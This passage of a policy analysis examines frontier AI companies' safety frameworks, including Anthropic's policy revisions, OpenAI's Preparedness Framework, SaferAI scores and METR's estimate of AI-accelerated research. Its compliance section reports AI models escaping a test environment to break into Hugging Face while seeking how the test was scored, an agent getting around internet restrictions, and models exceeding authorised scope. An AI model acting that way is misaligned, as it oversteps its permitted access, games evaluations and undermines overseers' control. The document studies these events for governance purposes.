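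Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House had passed its version of that bill by early November, but the Senate had not begun debating its own. As reported, the proposal would not authorise a joint pause.

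Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models pass specified thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon, but here a statute could clearly do something that companies cannot safely do themselves, however sincere they are.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

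Regulation may create its own competition problem. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators and wants governments to require them at other companies. The newspaper says Amodei plays both roles in "Bootleggers and Baptists", economist Bruce Yandle's name for alliances between people who profit from a ban and people who support it on moral grounds.

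The worry about market concentration is reasonable because compliance often costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and half for one that brings in $400 million. A smaller company might manage with a much cheaper evaluator, but only if the law allowed it.

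The best reply is that lawmakers can exempt smaller firms. California's SB 53 applies its framework requirement to large developers, and Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance work. In Congress, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have required only the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year. Its sponsors later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would put the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

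A size-based exemption protects small firms better than it protects start-ups trying to compete at the frontier, which will eventually grow too large to qualify. By then, though, they will be spending so much on computing power that compliance costs should matter less. A small developer with a dangerous model is a harder problem. Exempting that developer protects competition but reduces safety, so lawmakers may need a rule based on capability as well as size.

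Some critics fear the opposite, that large companies will support weak rules to block stronger ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported. The law made audits optional, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology. The paper warns that a federal AI law could similarly require some basic disclosures and prevent states from asking for more.

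Both are reasons to watch closely when companies help write laws, but self-governance does not avoid the problem, because incumbents write their own frameworks entirely. AI Central points out that a company that helps set an industry safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model meets it. If customers or insurers came to expect everyone to meet that threshold, it could keep out newcomers even though no legislature had voted on it.

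### Promises that could help

A company framework could still address some of the ways safety measures affect competition. When a company restricts a model, it could publish the criteria for access, apply them equally to its competitors and customers, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. An outside reviewer could check whether the company had denied anyone access for commercial reasons. The company might need to keep some security details private.

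A company's framework could also extend the review of major contracts to exclusive deals and investments by cloud providers. For safety talks with rivals, Mondaq recommends that companies define the collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and consider whether they are excluding anyone. These rules would be sensible to include in a framework, and a company could adopt them without waiting for an exemption.

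A limit on the company's own market share would be much harder to include. A company could adopt one by itself, but it would have to turn customers away and explain this to its investors. If it agreed on market shares with its rivals, they would be dividing the market, which American courts normally treat as illegal whatever the reason. Competition authorities, by contrast, can act against a company without its consent.

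## How firmly the wording binds the company

A company could add jobs or market power to its framework without committing itself to anything, if it worded the new passages loosely enough. The existing passages on weapons and cyberattack raise the same problem, because two promises that sound equally serious can leave a company with very different amounts of freedom.

### Telling a duty from an intention

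In a safety framework, "will" commits the company to act, "may" only permits it to, and adding "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether a duty applies. Anthropic has revised its policy often, and the different versions include examples of most kinds of wording. The table quotes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

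| Anthropic's words | Version | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| "we will delete model weights" | 2.2 | Keeping the weights of a model that Anthropic could not secure even with interim measures |
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | 3.4 | A gap of more than six months |
| "we will strive to avoid" weakening safety goals merely because Anthropic cannot meet them | 3.4 | Not trying, which an outsider could hardly prove |
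| "we would strongly consider pausing" | 3.4 | Refusing even to think about a pause |
| "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | 2.2 | Nothing, because this is a permission |

Even a firmly worded commitment does little to bind a company if its terms are vague. In one scenario, Anthropic "will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" before it goes ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and presumes that Anthropic will judge its own. He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs.

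A framework also binds a company more firmly if it has already named the safeguards. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. For that level, Anthropic listed the kinds of attacker its security had to withstand and expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees for security and related work. An outsider could ask whether it had done these things. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, but wrote only that it planned to describe that standard in a future update, so nobody could say in advance what would satisfy it.

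Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. They also decided what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous, so the company would seldom lose a dispute over the wording.

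The same two people propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects part of the board, but the policy gives it no veto over amendments. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give earlier notice.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues examined all twelve published frameworks for commitments of this kind. Their study for SaferAI, first published in December 2025 and later revised, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

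The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Best of all peers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks are still under development.

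Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A company might, for example, accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people. Outsiders could then ask whether the safeguards keep the risk below that figure, and they would notice if the company changed it to one in a thousand. Most companies instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

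Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. They test for dangers already on their lists, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but describe no process for discovering others. For loss of control, they typically offer research directions instead of safeguards.

Oversight is weak too. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role with little detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. They also do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

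Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to change a rule. But if it publishes neither a list of changes nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own risk management than as a way for others to hold the companies to account.

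The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a long framework. They also depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is, and two reviewers could reasonably give the same passage different scores. SaferAI is also not fully independent, since it helped G42 write its framework, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study.

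Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The current policy might gain points for its Risk Reports and lose some for its weaker wording on pausing. The 54% figure is harder for companies to dismiss than their individual scores, because it counts only provisions that at least one company has already put in writing.

### Pausing before and after February 2026

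Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed most of the firm wording on pausing.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Carry out Anthropic's own plans; promote stricter recommendations for the industry |
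| ASL-3 safeguards are necessary but not ready | Use interim measures that give the same assurance | Report the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Interim measures cannot prevent misuse | Withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one | No equivalent |
| Interim measures cannot protect the weights | Delete the weights | No equivalent |
| A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security | Pause training until that security is in place and sufficient | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
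| Preparing for a pause | Write procedures, run exercises and warn people inside the company | No equivalent |

The details of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy were less absolute than its general rule. Anthropic expected to need the harshest measures only rarely, because it could use interim ones first. Training could also continue with ASL-3 security in place, even if Anthropic had not yet met the ASL-3 deployment standard. Still, the steps were definite enough for an employee to notice if the company skipped one. Under version 3.0, Anthropic remains free to pause, but continuing would seldom breach the policy.

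### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic gives the collective action problem as its main reason. Like METR before it, Anthropic worries that a pause by a cautious developer would leave AI development to careless ones. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic also explained which of its original hopes for the policy had failed. It had expected capability thresholds to produce agreement about danger. When a model crossed one, Anthropic planned to add safeguards and use the test results to persuade governments and competitors to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were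 available by the time such studies finished.

Governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards for later levels looked unachievable for one company alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

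The old rule may also have discouraged honest assessments, because it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a higher threshold. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, such a declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

These arguments are serious, but they are stronger against a long pause that no competitor joins than against a delay of a few weeks to finish a security upgrade, which version 2.2 could also have required. Anthropic reports that the earlier policy had worked at the lower level. Having to meet the ASL-3 standard led the company to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and it implemented the whole standard at reasonable cost. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause at that level and dropped it only for the levels it considered unattainable.

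Williams and Freund add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Writing in early 2026, they thought it was doing less than that logic implied. That September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown.

### What replaced the commitment, and four later amendments

In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its Risk Reports and some commitments that depend on competitors. It then amended the policy four times in less than five months:

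- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** made explicit that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the policy doesn't list. It also clarified the threshold for automated AI research.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews and required Anthropic to brief it regularly.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording includes comparable damage.
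- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** revised the automated-research threshold again and reduced the number of employees who must receive complete Risk Reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Now at least 200 employees must, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic must also disclose each redaction in the public version.

None of these amendments restores a duty to pause. Version 3.2 is the clearest improvement, because it gives some power to people who do not run the company. The change to internal access weakens a check on the company, since employees who see the complete report can object if the public version hides too much. But Anthropic has a plausible reason for it, as sensitive information is harder to keep secret when a company grows.

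Anthropic publishes its reasons for each amendment and a marked-up comparison for most of the small ones. This partly addresses SaferAI's complaint about unexplained revisions. For version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, it published an explanation but listed no comparison.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its original proposal, led the work on version 3.0. He now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He argues that version 3.0 still serves the original purposes of pushing the company to improve its safeguards, trying out practices that regulators could adopt, and building agreement about the risks. He also considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because whoever writes it has less reason to play down what they find.

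thezvi disagrees on almost every point. He thinks the purpose of the safety levels, as outsiders understood them, was to tie Anthropic's hands, so that it would have to do what it had promised or admit that it hadn't. In his view, version 3.0 is a plan of action with no real commitments, and a company can always convince itself of its own safety case if the release matters enough. He also charges Anthropic with breaking promises that people had relied on when they made important decisions. In thezvi's companion post on trust, he points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

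In a discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, a commenter writes that Anthropic employees had contrasted the RSP with vaguer promises, called it an explicit commitment, and told the commenter to hold the company to it. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits version 2.2 of the policy, in which Anthropic described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

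Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They also value the new reports, especially for covering models in internal use. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

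Anthropic kept to its rules for changing the policy when it removed the promise that had drawn most attention to it, because it used its openly stated general power to amend the policy. It did not use the exception its defenders can point to, a footnote in version 2.2 that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

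Whether that change broke a promise depends on how much weight one gives the small print. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the policy could reasonably feel misled. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change, which matters more for the comparison with law.

### How the three companies' frameworks treat competitors

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

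In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote that later appeared in version 2.2. It reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic's own models would add little to it. Before lowering its safeguards for this reason, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The footnote set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower the safeguards.

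Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do more, whereas it previously started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. If all competitors with a model past the automated-research threshold can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will at least match them and delay its own work until it does. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument.

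Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so. thezvi points out that the policy contains no commitment for the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. Since version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic has written that it would strongly consider a pause in such cases.

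OpenAI's current framework has a clause closer to Anthropic's old one, with more conditions. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

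In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it did not promise to keep stronger safeguards than the least careful developer.

All three companies made room for competition, but only OpenAI's clause sets a lower limit relative to the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let a whole industry weaken its standards over time. Whether that happens depends a good deal on the details of the clause.

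### Two firms and a falling standard

Suppose Firm A and Firm B both sell models that could help someone make a pathogen. Firm A's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and Firm B's block 90%. The filters also block some harmless questions, which annoys customers, so both firms would weaken them if their frameworks allowed it. The firms take turns deciding whether to weaken their filters.

In a hypothetical case, two firms' frameworks each let the firm weaken its filters whenever its rival's are weaker, with no lower limit. Each firm chooses to go five points below the other. Firm B blocks 90, so Firm A drops to 85. Firm B now has the stronger filters, so it drops to 80. Firm A then drops to 75, and Firm B to 70.

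Now suppose a firm may drop only if it stays at least one point above its rival, much as OpenAI's clause requires. Firm A can drop from 95 to 91. Firm B is already below Firm A, so it cannot drop at all, and the decline stops.

This good result depends on accurate measurement. A firm can test its own filters thoroughly but knows much less about its rival's. Suppose each firm thinks the other's filters are ten points weaker than they are. Firm B's filters score 90, but Firm A thinks they score 80 and lowers its own to 81. Firm B then thinks Firm A's filters score 71 and lowers its own to 72, and so on.

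| | No lower limit | Stay above the rival, accurate estimates | Stay above the rival, estimates ten points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 95, B 90 | A 95, B 90 | A 95, B 90 |
| Firm A moves | A 85 | A 91 | A 81 |
| Firm B moves | B 80 | No change | B 72 |
| Firm A moves | A 75 | No change | A 63 |
| Firm B moves | B 70 | No change | B 54 |
| Dangerous requests answered, if each firm receives 100 | 55 | 19 | 83 |

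At the start, the firms together answered 15 of the 200 dangerous requests. By the last column they answer 83, even though each firm sincerely believed at every step that it was the more careful of the two. Errors in the other direction would stop this increase, but a firm that wants weaker filters has little reason to look for mistakes in its own favour.

The example is simplified. Real firms don't adjust their safeguards in neat turns, and they have other reasons to keep their filters strong, such as their reputation and the fear of lawsuits. But the example shows where a clause needs attention. If an independent tester measured both firms the same way, the results in the last column would match those in the middle one.

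A requirement that no change meaningfully increase the overall risk helps only if the firm compares each change with the original level of risk. A firm that compares each change only with the previous level, and regards two more harmful requests answered in every hundred as negligible, could make ten such changes and end up answering 20 more in every hundred.

The simplest remedy is a minimum that doesn't depend on what the rival does. If both firms had to block at least 90 requests, Firm A could drop to 90, but neither firm could go lower, however badly they misjudged each other. Anthropic now has something like this for its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it promises to maintain or improve whatever its competitors do. The current policy is firmer here than version 2.2, whose footnote had no such minimum. But Anthropic can amend the minimum too, and would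 be most tempted to when a competitor was winning customers with weaker filters. If a public authority set the minimum for both firms, neither could lower it in response to the other.

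## Whether companies have done what their frameworks say

A minimum standard protects people only if the company follows it. Since 2023, AI companies have sometimes made sacrifices for safety, such as delaying training and shelving a model, but their frameworks required only some of them. The most serious known failure, in July 2026, happened during an internal test, a stage that OpenAI's framework barely covered.

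### The White House commitments

The most systematic check on voluntary promises covers an older set, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

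The sixteen companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Companies have good reasons to hide some details from thieves, but they could still publish enough for others to check whether they have kept the promise. A high score does not guarantee effective safeguards either, since OpenAI came first on disclosure and less than a year later its models broke out of a test environment.

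### Decisions that came at a cost

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best example of a framework working roughly as written. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with stronger filters and tighter security. The framework appears to have changed the outcome, because Anthropic had described the safeguards before it knew which model would need them. Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic.

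But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, a group that included employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, criticised the change at the time. Anthropic says it met the standard in force at release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the earlier one.

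OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 are harder to classify. Its framework called for halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment and put its largest planned frontier run on hold. Many Astra and cyber research projects also had to wait until they could meet a stricter security standard.

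The framework probably influenced these pauses, since a Critical rating would have required a halt. But Astra did not yet have that rating, and OpenAI let some work continue under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Because OpenAI was writing its own Critical standard during these weeks, nobody outside the company could say in advance what would justify ending a halt.

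OpenAI also accepted a longer-lasting expense. Constantin reports that its new monitoring samples every token, the pieces of text that a model processes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not require anything so specific.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for this behaviour and covers most of it under research topics. The framework might still have required safeguards against misalignment because GPT-6.1 Astra was the successor to a Critical model, but the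 reported reason for shelving it was the test results, so the decision looks more like one made separately from the framework.

The same month, OpenAI paused nearly all other tool-using work with its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in training had got around a restriction on its internet access. The controls OpenAI had tightened only a month earlier were evidently not enough.

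Anthropic's latest delay was more clearly voluntary. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to an Associated Press story on WPXI, pretraining will move from November to January, and Anthropic will wait longer if its safety progress is unsatisfactory. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

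A six-week delay matters because, as Amodei put it, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have punished the company. Outsiders can't tell when pretraining would otherwise have begun, so they have to take Amodei's word for how much time Anthropic gave up.

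The decision surprised at least one close reader of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model by itself. The delay is some evidence for Anthropic's view that it can act carefully without the binding promise to pause that it removed in February. But with that promise gone, Anthropic could skip the delay next time without breaking any rule.

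Amodei also announced that each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving later ones. Lotz describes this as experimental. Because the number of days is fixed, someone inside the company can at least easily check whether Anthropic waited.

### A late system card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which a company gives a model's test results and safeguards. At Seoul, xAI had promised the public some account of how it was putting its safety commitments into practice, but so far it had published only a draft framework. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside could examine the results, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release.

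In late August, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a finished framework and a model card with test results. The Seoul text doesn't set a deadline for such reports, so xAI could argue that it had complied with the wording. But outsiders had no chance to object before customers started using the model, and there is no sign that the draft framework affected the release. This kind of failure is the easiest to detect because anyone can see that a document is missing.

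### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated.

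Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source. OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine what the models had done. In August, METR reported that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored and less at stealing answers, which differs somewhat from OpenAI's first account.

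It is unclear whether OpenAI had broken its framework, because most of the duties in version 2 didn't apply to a test like this one:

| Duty in version 2 | Whether it covered the test |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse before a High model's release | No, because OpenAI was not releasing the models |
| Security controls while developing a High model | Yes, if the models were High, but these controls deal mainly with protecting the model from attackers |
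| Protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability | Unclear, because a test may not count as internal use |
| Safeguards while developing a Critical model | Only if OpenAI had already judged a model to be Critical |

The framework also gave OpenAI a reason to remove some protections, because the company tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. OpenAI wrote that it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure cyber ability. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it makes secure containment much more important.

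Constantin adds that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI had to choose precautions for testing the prototype before the tests could show how dangerous it was. A safer rule would assume that a new model is dangerous until tests suggest otherwise. OpenAI's August monitoring requirement partly follows this rule, because it applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, whatever its rating.

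According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so these tests could not have triggered any cyber safeguard under it.

### Anthropic's claims about faster research

Compliance is harder to judge with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because people can disagree about whether the company has reached it. A doubling of AI progress counts even if Anthropic only expects it.

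In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

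In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

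Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

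In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### METR's estimate of a doubling

METR published a much more detailed assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for over eleven weeks. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

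METR's main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. It plotted Anthropic's models on this index over time and compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. METR's findings correspond only partly to the conditions in Anthropic's policy:

| What Anthropic's policy asks | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Has progress in overall capabilities doubled? | Scores on well-specified tasks are rising about 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
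| Compared with what? | METR used March 2024 to October 2025; the policy uses progress without significant help from AI |
| Is automation plausibly a substantial part of the reason? | AI probably causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is very uncertain |
| Would the trend probably bring further acceleration? | There is a significant risk of it, and METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months |

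The first row matters most. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can score. Much of a researcher's work, such as deciding which problem deserves a month of effort, is less clearly defined, and models may be improving more slowly at it. METR also considered overall figures of 1.3 or 3 unsurprising.

The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

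METR could also see models that the public could not. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

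METR's estimate and Anthropic's September finding may be easier to reconcile than they look. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as the baseline and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times the baseline (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). It could then be true both that AI had not doubled the rate of progress by itself and that the rate had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The policy's wording fits the second reading better, since it requires only that AI be a substantial part of the cause.

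Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks the threshold has already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she also works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double overall progress. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, so she suggests a figure of around ten times.

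Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That is very close to Cotra's figure, but it is weak confirmation. The staff estimate comes partly from informal Slack polls, and METR had already warned about such self-reports in May. Cotra's figure depends on a very simple model of research and could be far too high or too low.

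### Anthropic's ruling

Anthropic decided the question five days after METR published. Zinner traces the decision through three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays Gizmodo's reporting, describes the same change.

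A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Acting on expectations is also sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will probably act too late.

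Zinner found no separate announcement of the ruling in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed the ruling to investors because it was preparing to sell shares, which requires a company to disclose important risks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

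It is not yet clear what the ruling changed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had planned to take specific steps by this point to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. The November delay should help with security, but Amodei presented it as voluntary, and reaching the threshold did not by itself require a delay under the policy.

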